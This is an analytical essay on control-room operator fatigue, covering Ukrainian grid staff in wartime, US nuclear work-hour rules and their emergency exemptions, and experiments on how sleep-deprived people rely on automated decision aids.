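Chornobyl's staff eventually moved to a more sustainable roster. The war had cut the rail route through Belarus, so by 2023 they made 10-day trips to the plant, with four day shifts, four night shifts and two days of travel, and then rested for 10 days. If each shift lasted 12 hours, as before the war, they averaged 96 hours in 20 days, or about 34 a week. That leaves plenty of time to recover, although staff switch from days to nights midway through each stay.

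### Load shedding as a daily routine

On 19 November 2025, after another mass attack, some regions of Ukraine had emergency power cuts. Operators then replaced these with hourly outage schedules, which applied in every region that day, according to the Ministry of Energy's daily grid bulletin, *Ситуація в енергосистемі на 19 листопада* (2025). In the Dnipropetrovsk region, the local grid company had been applying such schedules on Ukrenergo's orders since 22 October. It was still doing so 69 days later, on 30 December, and had to explain to customers why the schedules changed so often (DTEK Dnipro Grids, *Why are the schedules of power shutdowns stricter and frequently updated?*, 2025).

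Outage schedules are easier on operators than the orders ERCOT improvised at 2 a.m., because everyone knows in advance which customers will lose power. But the grid they are based on keeps changing. Zaichenko said that Ukraine was losing generating capacity "almost every 10 days". Most of the hydropower dams, which once adjusted their output quickly to match demand, have been destroyed or are under occupation. McDonnell (2025) reports in *Ukraine's grid confronts the possibility of total collapse* that operators now have to balance the grid by cutting demand.

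Ukrainian operators also have a task that peacetime operators do not. When Ukrenergo learns of incoming missiles or drones, it must redirect power away from the likely target substations before the strike. A mistake could overload the remaining lines.

Nobody can tell these operators when the emergency will end. In October 2026, Russia began a new campaign to cut Kyiv off from the grid, according to *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine’s energy grid this winter* (Culverwell, 2026). The year's biggest mass attack on the energy system followed in early November.

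### Getting better at the job while getting more tired

Zaichenko told McDonnell in December 2025 that Ukraine had not suffered an uncontrolled nationwide blackout since 2022. This is only limited evidence that exhaustion has not been steadily ruining operators' work, because Ukraine now has more air defence than in 2022, concrete shelters around most of Ukrenergo's transformers, a large stock of spare parts and many more small generators. Any of these could have made up for a decline in operators' performance.

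Practice could have done so as well. Operators who have rerouted power before dozens of attacks can probably do it again after sleeping badly. The laboratory experiments suggest they would have more trouble when an attack breaks the pattern. Russia has changed its methods repeatedly, and in 2025 Zaichenko expected it to try again to split the grid between east and west, as it had done in 2023. Tired crews might struggle with such changes, but this is a guess from experiments on other people, since no public account of a Ukrainian control room describes an error of this kind.

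It is also hard to tell whether workers get used to the danger. Volodymyr said of the missile strikes, "Now we're used to it." Three winters later, a department head at another DTEK plant told The Kyiv Independent that seeing missiles hit the plant still strained the nerves.

### Interviews, records and missing measurements

Official records made at the time support the number of people at Chornobyl and the dates when they were relieved and when power was cut. Accounts of hours of sleep, shift lengths, staff shortages and exhaustion come from interviews, some conducted a year or more after the events. Accounts of the bunkers and the rerouting of power come from statements by Ukrenergo's chief executive.

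The interviews probably leave out the worst cases. Journalists meet the operators who stayed, usually at plants whose owners control what reporters may publish. Operators also have little reason to tell a reporter about a mistake that cut off a city. DTEK asked Reuters to withhold even the plant's output, in case the figure helped Russia plan further strikes.

No published study appears to have measured sleep or errors among Ukraine's grid or power-plant operators, though researchers have studied strain in other Ukrainian workers. Pinchuk, Goto and colleagues (2022) studied crisis helpline staff in *Mental health of helpline staff in Ukraine during the 2022 Russian invasion*, and Golonka, Tukaiev and colleagues (2025) surveyed 96 doctors, nurses and paramedics in *The role of psychosocial stressors in PTSD development among medical staff*. The IAEA set up a counselling programme to help keep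 nuclear operating staff fit for duty, according to the Chornobyl plant's website, but counselling does not measure how alert operators are during night shifts.

Ukrenergo presumably records when its operators give each switching instruction. Comparing those times with the duty rosters could show whether operators slow down towards the end of a night shift or a winter. But the logs would also be valuable to Russia, so they are unlikely to become public while the war continues.

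## Limits on working hours, and how they are lifted in an emergency

After Russia's invasion, staff at one Ukrainian substation switched to 24-hour shifts. A regulator could forbid such hours in peacetime, but the reliability standards for North America's grid don't limit system operators' hours. The strictest limits in the US power industry cover control-room operators, guards and some maintenance staff at nuclear plants. Regulators loosened those limits for hurricanes and the 2020 pandemic, and may soon make some of that flexibility permanent.

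### From sleeping operators to a federal rule

In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The NRC already had guidelines on working hours, but plant managers could authorise exceptions. In 1999 Barry Quigley, an operator at another nuclear plant, petitioned the NRC for enforceable limits. The NRC published them in 2008 as Subpart I of Part 26 of its regulations, and plants began to apply them in 2009.

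Such limits might not have kept Peach Bottom's operators awake. Jensen found in another nuclear control room that people get sleepy on quiet nights even when they work normal hours. The limits deal more directly with Quigley's concern about heavy overtime.

The page on work hours in NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* explains how the ordinary limits work, and NRC (2020), a set of instructions for the agency's staff, gives the looser ones that it allowed during the pandemic. For control-room operators on 12-hour shifts at a running reactor, they compare as follows:

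| | Ordinary limit | Pandemic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Work in any 24 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Work in any 48 hours | 26 hours | None |
| Work in any 7 days | 72 hours | 86 hours |
| Break between shifts | 10 hours, with some exceptions | 10 hours |
| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days | None, but at most 14 shifts in a row |
| Days off | 2.5 a week on average | 6 in any 30 days |

The ordinary limits allow an operator to work six 12-hour shifts, or 72 hours, in seven days, but not to keep up that pace for a month. Days off must average 2.5 a week over a roster cycle of up to six weeks, which leaves an average of 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours, a week. Before each shift, the company must also check that the operator will have had a 34-hour break in the 216 hours before the end of the shift, including any overtime.

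An operator can keep within these limits and still be very tired. Someone who gets up at 7 a.m., starts work at 7 p.m. and stays for the full 16 hours will have been awake for 28 hours by the end. Twelve hours of night work count the same as 12 hours of day work. Phone calls from work during a break do not count unless they add up to more than about 30 minutes, so three 10-minute calls could wake an operator three times without shortening the official rest.

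### Waivers, one person at a time

eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions*, the online text of the regulation, allows a plant to exceed the limits by granting a waiver, which requires two separate judgements. First, a shift manager or senior site manager must decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a danger to safety, or to keep the site secure. Then a supervisor trained in fatigue management must assess the worker face to face and conclude that the worker can do the job safely.

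The supervisor must consider at least the past 14 days of work, the time of day of the extra hours, and whether a lapse could affect equipment that matters for safety. The supervisor may also set conditions, and the company must record the reasons for the waiver. As far as practicable, companies should use waivers only for circumstances they could not reasonably have controlled.

The assessment must take place no more than four hours before the extra work begins. In an example from the waivers page of NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, a worker with unique skills stays past the 16-hour limit to finish repairing a piece of safety equipment. The supervisor can assess this worker after 12 hours at the earliest. If the worker started at noon, that would be midnight, and the extra work would begin at 4 a.m., in the circadian low. The supervisor would then have to predict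 how alert the worker will be four hours later. The supervisor may also badly need the repair finished, which makes it harder to send the worker home.

A waiver should end when it is no longer needed. In another of the NRC's examples, one guard is working a second shift under a waiver and a colleague has come in on a day off. If one of their two posts closes halfway through the shift, the guard with the waiver must be the one to go home.

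The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) reports that plants have granted few waivers and that the number has fallen since 2009. The agency takes this as evidence that the limits work, but the document does not give annual counts.

The waiver count is also an unreliable measure of fatigue. Each limit that a worker exceeds in each work period counts as one waiver. If four people each exceeded two limits on three shifts to repair one machine, the plant would report 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 waivers. But a plant needs no waivers during a declared emergency or for staff covered by an exemption. The longest hours may therefore never be counted, and a fall in waivers is weak evidence of how tired people become in a prolonged emergency.

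### Hurricanes and declared emergencies

Section 26.207(d) of the fatigue rule exempts a plant from the limits on hours, breaks and days off during any emergency declared under its emergency plan. It sets no looser limits in their place and no maximum duration for the exemption. The rest of the rule stays in force, so workers can still declare themselves too tired to work, and supervisors can still assess them.

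Hurricanes exposed a gap in this arrangement. Plants typically declare an emergency when the wind reaches hurricane force, 74 miles per hour, but travel becomes unsafe above about 40. Companies therefore bring staff in early and keep them on site, sometimes for several days before the declaration. The ordinary limits still apply until then, and hours worked before the storm count towards them. An operator who has just worked four 12-hour shifts can work only 24 more hours before reaching the weekly limit.

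In September 2009, just before plants had to comply with the new rule, the NRC told its staff they could choose not to penalise plants in this position. To qualify, a plant had to be under an official hurricane watch, expect dangerous travel conditions and send non-essential staff away. It also had to ask for an exemption and have written procedures that gave off-duty people time and a place to rest. This leniency could last until enough fresh staff returned to run normal shifts, typically within 72 hours of the end of the emergency. In 2011 the Waterford nuclear plant in Louisiana obtained an exemption for hurricanes.

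During a storm, the requirement to provide somewhere to rest may protect operators more than any limit on hours could. If a plant brings in two full crews, each can work 12 hours and sleep for part of the other 12, but with only one crew, as at Chornobyl for 25 days, nobody can relieve the people on duty, whatever the limit on hours.

### The pandemic exemptions

On 28 March 2020 the NRC offered every operating nuclear plant a quick way to obtain the looser limits. At least 24 hours before exceeding the ordinary limits, a plant had to tell the NRC in writing that it could no longer meet them. Officials aimed to answer within three days and could approve a request by telephone. They compared each application with a checklist and could not accept weaker protections or demand stronger ones through this route. The Quad Cities plant in Illinois had its exemption by 8 April.

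According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About COVID-19 Part 26 Work Hour Control Exemption*, a plant could qualify without any infected workers if the pandemic had affected its staffing indirectly, for example because the company had separated its crews to slow the spread of the virus. The NRC explained that the 2008 rule did not account for a sudden and potentially long shortage of staff. It agreed that shutting down all the reactors would generally have lowered the demand for staff, but argued that the country needed their electricity during a health emergency. A grid company does not have the option of shutting down the grid until its operators recover.

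Each exemption lasted 60 days. Plants could ask for more time, but the NRC would then consider the hours people had already worked.

Under the looser limits, an operator with six days off in 30 could work 24 shifts of 12 hours, or 288 hours. That averages 67 hours a week, compared with 54 under the ordinary rule. The limit on work in any 48-hour period was also lifted, so an operator could work 16 hours, take 10 hours off and work another 16, for a total of 32 hours of work in 42. Neither set of limits counts handovers as work, so they were additional to these hours.

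The NRC still required staff to watch one another for signs of impairment and supervisors to follow up such cases, and workers could still report that they were too tired. But plants no longer needed a waiver for exempted staff to work beyond the ordinary limits, so nobody had to assess each person before each long shift. Protection now depended on staff noticing a problem, and after two weeks of 12-hour shifts they would have been tired themselves.

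### The revision proposed in 2026

The NRC proposed on 26 June 2026 to make the pandemic limits a permanent option. They would apply during a "sequestration event", when staff have to stay at a reactor because outside conditions such as severe weather, a public health emergency or damaged local infrastructure threaten its safe operation. The company would decide for itself that such an event had begun and record its reasons. It would have to return to the ordinary limits as soon as practicable, and within 60 days of the start unless the NRC granted an exemption.

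If the same rule had covered grid companies in 2020, New York's eight weeks of living on site would have fitted within the 60 days, but PJM's first sequestration, which lasted 73 days, would not have.

For hurricanes, the proposal could protect workers better than section 26.207(d) does, because a plant that chose the new option would have to keep to the 86-hour week and the 10-hour breaks until the event ended. But the proposal leaves section 26.207(d) unchanged, so a declared emergency would still lift the ordinary limits. The proposal would also remove the NRC's advance review, which in 2020 at least let the agency see which plants were short of staff. The NRC's explanation cites the 2020 exemptions as a precedent but gives no measurements of how alert people were while working under them.

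Two other changes would affect oversight. Plants would no longer send the NRC an annual report on waivers and fatigue, but would keep the records for inspectors. All operating plants could also assess fatigue by video, as long as a trained person was in the room with the worker. The current text allows this only at plants licensed under a newer set of rules for advanced reactors. Video could make it easier to find an assessor who does not need the worker to stay at work.

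The NRC has also proposed separate rules for microreactors, very small reactors that may run with few staff and a lot of automation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company could design its own fitness-for-duty programme if it showed that the reactor would need no operator action to keep radiation doses below a set threshold after an accident, or that no credible human error could push doses above that threshold. The rules would therefore be stricter where a tired person could do more harm. By that reasoning, today's grid control rooms would need strict rules, because their operators still take most control actions themselves.

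*Rulemaking Activities Planned* (NRC, 2026), a schedule from February 2026, set 23 November as the publication date for the final security and fitness-for-duty rule. The proposed rule had appeared 39 days behind that schedule. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order. The NRC does not seem to have published the final fatigue provisions by early December, which would leave the 2008 limits and their existing exceptions in force.

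### Pipeline controllers and system operators

Oil and gas pipeline controllers do work much like a system operator's. They watch screens in a control room day and night, respond to alarms and operate distant equipment. US pipeline safety regulations require their employers to limit working hours, though the limit may include an exception for emergencies. Employers must also arrange shifts so that controllers have enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and teach controllers and their supervisors to recognise fatigue.

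The regulations let each pipeline company choose its own maximum working hours. This makes them more flexible than the nuclear rule but also weaker, because a company could choose a high limit and then lift it in an emergency. Even so, the company must set a limit in advance.

NERC's personnel standards require grid companies to put certified operators in charge of the grid and to train them, but do not specify a maximum shift, a minimum break or a weekly limit. General US labour law requires overtime pay for many workers but does not cap an adult's hours either. The limits for system operators therefore come from company policies and union contracts. In EPRI's survey of utilities, only about a quarter of sites had rules that went beyond the law.

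A legal limit would matter most at companies with the fewest spare operators. A 54-hour limit would hardly affect ISO New England's operators in normal times, but at a small company one resignation or illness might push the remaining operators past it.

The European Union's Working Time Directive, which covers grid operators along with most other workers, caps the average week at 48 hours, including overtime, and requires 11 consecutive hours of rest a day. Countries may allow exceptions to the daily rest for work that has to continue around the clock, and the directive lists electricity transmission as an example. Workers must normally receive equivalent rest later. The 48-hour average still applies, although some countries let individual workers agree to exceed it. Compensatory rest would be a useful addition to the US nuclear rule, which requires no rest specifically to make up for hours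 worked in a declared emergency.

### A tired operator or an empty chair

The case for lifting the limits is that leaving a desk empty may be worse than keeping a tired operator at it. If a relief crew cannot reach the control room, it would be absurd for the law to require the operators already there to leave. Even if some stayed, they would have to cover the empty desk as well as their own.

SPAR-H, the method for estimating human error, gives a rough comparison. A tired operator who faces a difficult diagnosis during a storm has about a 17% chance of getting it wrong. Suppose that this operator goes home and a rested colleague takes over the second desk, with barely enough time for both. The method multiplies the risk by 10 for barely adequate time, by 2 for stress and by 2 for complexity, a total of 40:

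(0.01 × 40) / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29

The rested but overloaded operator would fail 29% of the time, so keeping the tired one would be safer. But this conclusion depends on SPAR-H's poorly supported multiplier of 5 for fatigue. With a multiplier of 10, which is plausible after several nights of short sleep, the two operators would be equally likely to fail.

Critics can reply that the limits are lifted when people are most tired. Section 26.207(d) applies equally to the first hour of an emergency and to its third week, although the case for it weakens with time. In the first hours, the company can do little to change who is on duty. By the third day, it has had time to bring in relief, and the original crew has built up more sleep debt.

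Many emergencies do not require longer hours. ERCOT's emergency lasted from early Monday to Friday morning. Two crews alternating 12-hour shifts from Monday to Friday would each have worked 60 hours, within the nuclear rule's ordinary limit of 72, if they had worked little the weekend before and could get to the building. The limits become an obstacle when relief cannot arrive, when illness removes a large part of the staff, or when the company already had too few operators. A company can avoid having too few operators, but an exception that applies automatically gives it less reason to do so.

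The pandemic limits are a reasonable compromise, because they let tired people keep working but still guarantee a break and some days off. However, they offset less of a staff shortage than they appear to. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes 3.1 operators at 54 hours each, or 2.5 at 67 hours. At a company with no reserves, loosening the limits makes up for the loss of about one operator in five. ISO New England, by contrast, could lose two of its six teams, a third of its operators, and the remaining four would still average only 42 hours a week.

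Reserve operators are expensive to train and keep in practice. Those who live an hour away can't get to work once the roads close, so a company that expects a storm has to bring in a second crew beforehand and give it somewhere quiet to sleep.

Fatigue-management plans try to reduce the harm that tired people do, as well as the hours they work. The nuclear rule combines its limits on hours with training, observation by colleagues, self-reporting and individual assessments. A plan for a grid control room could add scheduled naps, move optional switching out of the circadian low, and require a rested person to review any diagnosis a tired crew makes. These measures could continue during an emergency after the limits on hours had lapsed. They also deal with the effects of night work, which the limits largely do not address.

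Self-reporting is weak because it relies on people to recognise and admit fatigue, which not all of Sauer's cosmonauts seem to have done. An operator who recognises their fatigue may still keep quiet if reporting it would mean a double shift for a colleague. Self-reporting therefore works best where the company has a rested operator who can take over the desk.

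## Experiments on sleep-deprived operators with automated aids

When no relief crew can reach the control room, a grid company depends on tired operators and the software that helps them. The software could do harm if tired operators accept its advice without checking it, but they might instead check more carefully because they no longer trust themselves. *Effects of sleep restriction, sleep inertia, and overload on complex cognitive performance* (Wickens, Laux and colleagues, 2014) noted a lack of work that combined sleep loss with the overload that can follow an automation failure. The closest test is an experiment published in 2011 by psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Its participants were students, and no comparable experiment seems to have used grid operators.

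### A simulated plant at 4 a.m.

The Berlin psychologists trained 32 engineering students on a later version of the spacecraft life-support simulation that Sauer used with isolated crews. When a part such as a valve broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the student controlled the faulty subsystem by hand. If the student ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red and the manual work continued.

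The screen hid most readings until the student clicked on them, and then showed them for 10 seconds. This let the psychologists record which readings each student had checked before acting. As side tasks, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon about twice a minute to confirm the connection with the cabin.

Half of the students had a diagnosis aid, which identified the cause of each fault, and did the repair themselves. The other half had a repair aid, which also carried out every step of the repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis.

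Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 to 8 a.m., a week apart. On both days they got up at 8 a.m., so they had been awake for 20 hours when the night session began and for nearly 24 when it ended. Half of them did the night session first.

Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each block. Students worked alone in the first and last blocks and had the aid in the middle three, so the last block tested how well they performed after returning to manual work. At the end of the fourth block of the second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Sixteen students were tired when this happened and 16 were rested.

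The students rated their sleepiness at 4.67 on a seven-point scale at night, compared with 2.44 by day, and their simple reaction time slowed from 293 milliseconds by day to 309 at night.

### Faster repairs, slower side tasks

Without an aid, the students ordered the right repair at the first attempt for 92% of faults in the first block and 96% in the last. With one, they did so for more than 98%. These percentages were about the same at night as during the day, so the students were no less accurate when tired, even without an aid.

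Tiredness affected their speed instead. Students with the repair aid dealt with faults as quickly at night as by day. Those with the diagnosis aid were slower at night when they first used it, but caught up over the next two blocks. The repair aid also did more to keep oxygen within its limits.

When the aid stopped, this advantage reversed. Students who had relied on the repair aid took longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those who had used the diagnosis aid had no extra trouble at night. The diagnosis group had spent the previous two hours planning and carrying out repairs, while the repair group had mostly confirmed repairs. The evidence for this difference is weak, because it was only just statistically significant and the corresponding result for oxygen control was not.

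The aids did not fully maintain performance on the side tasks either. By day, students confirmed the connection in 1.91 seconds with an aid and 2.01 seconds without one. At night, students responded more slowly as the session went on, even while the aid was working.

Hockey, Wastell and Sauer had found a similar pattern in 1998, when they tested 16 people on an earlier version of the simulation with two different interfaces. After a night without sleep, the participants maintained their performance on the main task, but they had to work harder to do so and did worse on the side tasks. In a control room, the side tasks would include answering calls from power plants and looking for the next weak point. A tired crew with a good aid might therefore fix an overload promptly and still miss a call about the next one.

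### Tired students checked more

The 1998 experiment also suggested that sleep-deprived people look at fewer readings to save effort. If they did the same when using a decision aid, they would become more complacent.

The Berlin students, by contrast, examined a fault for longer at night before ordering a repair, 22.7 seconds compared with 19.6 seconds by day. They also looked at more of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis, 97% at night compared with 92% by day.

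The difference was much larger when the aid was wrong. Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 tired students did. The type of aid made no difference. The seven rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 61.5% of the necessary readings for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had looked at all of them. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on, so complacency had developed within two hours.

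Seven out of 16 is ordinary for rested people, but the tired group's result is unusual. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that between 21% and 75% of participants followed wrong advice in two earlier experiments of this kind.

The psychologists suggest that the tired students knew they were impaired and took extra care to compensate. The students may also have checked more to stay awake, which would fit Jensen's finding that nuclear operators felt more alert on busy nights. If so, the extra checking might disappear in an emergency, when operators have plenty of other work.

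Each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If tiredness made no difference, a gap this large would still appear in about 4% of such experiments. With one failure among 16 people, the true failure rate for tired students could be as high as 30%.

### Why operators might not do the same

The experiment made it easy for the students to check the aid. The psychologists had warned them that it could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. The students had also just spent four hours learning how the system worked, and they knew that someone was recording what they did. A system operator on a night shift may have had months of correct advice from an aid and no recent warning that it could be wrong.

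The students could also check a diagnosis with little more than a few clicks. On a real grid, an operator may have to run another simulation or call a substation while other alarms are sounding. Time pressure could change how much people rely on the aid, but findings conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as varying with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

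The students also lost only one night's sleep and worked for about four hours, so they may have been able to sustain a special effort throughout. Sauer's cosmonauts, who were isolated for 135 days, gradually checked some readings less often when everything seemed to be working.

Finally, the Berlin experiment tested only one of the two forms of automation bias. An alarm announced every fault, so the students never had to notice a problem that the automation had failed to report. Noticing such a problem takes steady attention without any prompt, which is what sleep loss harms most reliably.

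### Checking more without diagnosing better

A study hosted by NASA, *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* (Clegg, Wickens and colleagues), used the same simulated plant to separate the effects of the circadian low from those of a long time awake. Its 49 participants worked with the aid at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., and the researchers did not keep them awake the night before. Some of the 5 a.m. group had probably still slept less than usual.

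Like the tired students in Berlin, the 5 a.m. group was more careful. They inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often before the aid's first wrong diagnosis. They also took more steps to confirm that diagnosis than they had for the correct one before it. The 5 p.m. group treated the wrong diagnosis just like a correct one.

But the extra checking did not lead to better repairs. When the aid was right, 89% of the repairs participants ordered were correct. When it was wrong, only 17% were correct, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. When participants later worked without the aid, 66% were correct, so wrong advice was much worse than no advice.

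The most likely reason is that these participants had less training. They had 30 to 40 minutes of slides and one five-minute practice run, while the Berlin students had trained for four hours and passed a test. People who have barely learned a system can open the right gauge without knowing what the reading means. An operator who takes over an unfamiliar desk during a staff shortage could have the same problem, even when checking carefully.

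Clegg and colleagues also gave 47 people four tasks at once: steering a cursor, managing fuel tanks, answering radio messages, and watching lights and scales. They did about as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. on everything except the lights. They noticed 85% of the red lights in the afternoon but only 64% in the early morning, and this drop appeared only when the steering was difficult. They seem to have kept up the tasks that felt important and neglected the dull one. This suggests that fatigue may contribute to the second form of automation bias, since a tired operator who checks advice carefully may still fail to notice a warning light.

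The circadian low alone had less effect than Clegg and colleagues expected. They cite their group's earlier meta-analysis, in which sleep loss did about three times as much harm at night as by day.

### Automation can make people sleepy

The Berlin students had to deal with a fault about every seven minutes. Control rooms can be quiet for much longer, and automation makes them quieter. Driving experiments show what can happen to people who only have to supervise.

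In *Asleep behind the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues), 60 people drove along a simulated motorway. Half of them had slept for less than five hours on average and drove in the late evening, while the others had slept for nearly eight and drove during the day. Within each group, some people steered and others let the car drive itself. Trained observers rated how sleepy the drivers looked, with 1.5 indicating light fatigue and 3.3 intermediate fatigue:

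| | After 20 minutes | After 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving, short sleep | 3.7 | No average (most had finished) |
| Automated driving, normal sleep | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Manual driving, short sleep | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Manual driving, normal sleep | 0.7 | 0.9 |

After 20 minutes, well-rested drivers in automated cars looked sleepier than drivers who had slept badly but were steering. Several people in the automated cars closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) describes the same tendency on a real test track, where researchers recorded drivers' electrical brain activity.

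When they had to take over, drivers of automated cars took 12.2 seconds to look at the speedometer, compared with 10.4 seconds for people who had been driving all along. This suggests that they needed longer to work out what was going on. However, *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), concludes that most tired drivers can take over about as well as people without automation if they get 12 to 15 seconds' warning.

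An operator would probably need far longer than that, because a driver can see the road at once, whereas an operator who has stopped following the grid must reconstruct its state from many readings. But the drivers had nothing else to do, while an operator has calls to answer and outages to prepare. The driving results therefore apply best to quiet nights, when automation does most of the routine work and the operator is waiting for something to go wrong.

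### How much should the machine do?

The repair aid in Berlin helped more than the diagnosis aid while it worked and seemed to cause more trouble when it stopped working. In 2014 a group that included two of the Berlin psychologists looked for this trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Nearly all the participants had presumably slept normally.

For each experiment, the group ranked the versions of the automation by degree and correlated this ranking with people's scores. A correlation of +1 means that scores always rose with the degree of automation, −1 that they always fell, and 0 that they had no consistent relation to it.

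| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but people knew less about the system's state and coped worse when the automation stopped. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

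The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose or carried out actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after operators returned to manual control. The group concluded that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

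The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems. Only two of the six experiments appear to have tested return-to-manual performance, and both came from the Berlin laboratory and used the same simulated plant. One of them was the experiment on tired students. The method also ignores the size of an effect. When an experiment compares only two aids, any significant difference scores +1 or −1, so the borderline Berlin result entered the calculation as −1.

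In the other experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested 56 rested students, some with no aid and others with one of three, including an aid that recommended the steps of a repair but left students to carry them out. Only students who had used the fully automatic repair aid had trouble when they returned to manual work. This suggests that the risk rises when the machine starts to carry out actions, one step later than in the meta-analysis. If that is right, software that recommends a switching move and leaves the operator to make it would be safer than software that makes the move as soon as the operator approves.

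Professional operators may also react differently from students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported that as automation increased, licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who also wrote the meta-analysis) disputes this, mainly because the automation, a system of computerised procedures, never failed. A valve in the plant failed, and the crews could still use the procedures to deal with it. The experiment therefore shows how well people manage a fault with a working aid, but not how they manage without one. The paper also points out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings agreed with the trade-off.

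This objection is convincing, but it does not show that the meta-analysis applies to control rooms. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they say the question is still open.

### Tests on soldiers and doctors

Newer studies have tested people on work they were trained to do. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 active-duty US military personnel stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. Software circled likely targets but sometimes circled harmless objects or missed dangerous ones.

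The participants found 79% of the main targets when alert and 78.3% after a night without sleep. They accepted 27% of the software's wrong suggestions when alert and 23% at the end. As in Berlin, tiredness did not make people more likely to follow bad advice.

The sleep-deprived participants' confidence did become a poorer guide to whether they were right, mainly because they grew more confident in their false detections. They also came to trust the software less, although it worked the same way throughout. In a control room, this could make it harder for colleagues to decide when to rely on a tired operator who rejects the software's advice.

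The experiment cannot show that the software protected the participants from fatigue, because they never searched without it when they were tired. The software had also made no difference to their success when they were alert. Practice may have offset some of the effects of sleep loss.

Only one of these experiments, *The Effect of Accumulated Sleep Loss on Usability* (Fidock, Johnson and Stokes, 2015), covered several days of lost sleep. Its 13 military participants used a simulated digital command system after one night without sleep and two further nights of five hours' sleep. They completed their tasks as effectively as before but less efficiently. This pattern of sleep loss is closer to that of a prolonged emergency, but the sample is tiny.

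Doctors provide evidence from real work, although the time of day is the only indication of how tired they may have been. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed two randomised trials with 1,780 colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 13.7% of patients early in each half-day and 5.7% later. With AI, the rate barely fell, from 23.0% to 22.1%.

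By contrast, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) found that detection with AI declined over the day in 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, as reported in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*. With AI, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9% for a doctor's first three procedures but 39.9% for later ones. Without AI, it stayed at about 40% all day. They suspect alert fatigue, meaning that doctors respond less to the software's prompts after seeing many of them.

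The type of software may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues pooled results from several systems. Detection fell from 25.3% early to 14.7% late with one that only pointed out possible growths, as the Montreal software did. It held steady, at 19.5% and 20.0%, with another that monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the instrument. The late groups were small, and the fall was not statistically significant. Still, the pattern suggests software that keeps a tired person working carefully may stay useful longer than software that produces many alerts. The review *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* reports growing evidence that AI changes doctors' behaviour and where they look.

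### Calculating an operator's chance of error with an aid

A simple formula shows how the reliability of an aid and the care of its user combine. Let *r* be the probability that the aid gives the right diagnosis, and *a* the probability that the operator accepts a right one. Let *c* be the probability that the operator catches a wrong diagnosis and then finds the right one. Then:

error probability = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)

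The first part covers cases where the operator rejects good advice, and the second covers cases where the aid is wrong and the operator fails to correct it.

The following values are invented for illustration. Suppose that a good aid is right 95% of the time, and that its user accepts 99% of right diagnoses and corrects half of the wrong ones:

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345, or about 0.035

Now suppose that a poor aid is right 80% of the time and that its user, who has grown complacent, corrects only a fifth of its errors:

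0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.168

The rough SPAR-H estimates for a difficult diagnosis without an aid were 0.17 for a tired operator and 0.04 for a rested one.

| | No aid | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired operator | 0.17 | 0.035 | 0.168 |
| Rested operator | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.168 |

The good aid cuts the tired operator's errors by about four-fifths but hardly changes the rested operator's. The poor aid does not help the tired operator, and it makes the rested operator about four times as likely to fail, which removes the advantage of being rested.

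These results depend heavily on *c*. To do as well with the poor aid as without it, a rested operator would have to correct 84% of its wrong diagnoses (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04), while a tired operator would have to correct 19%.

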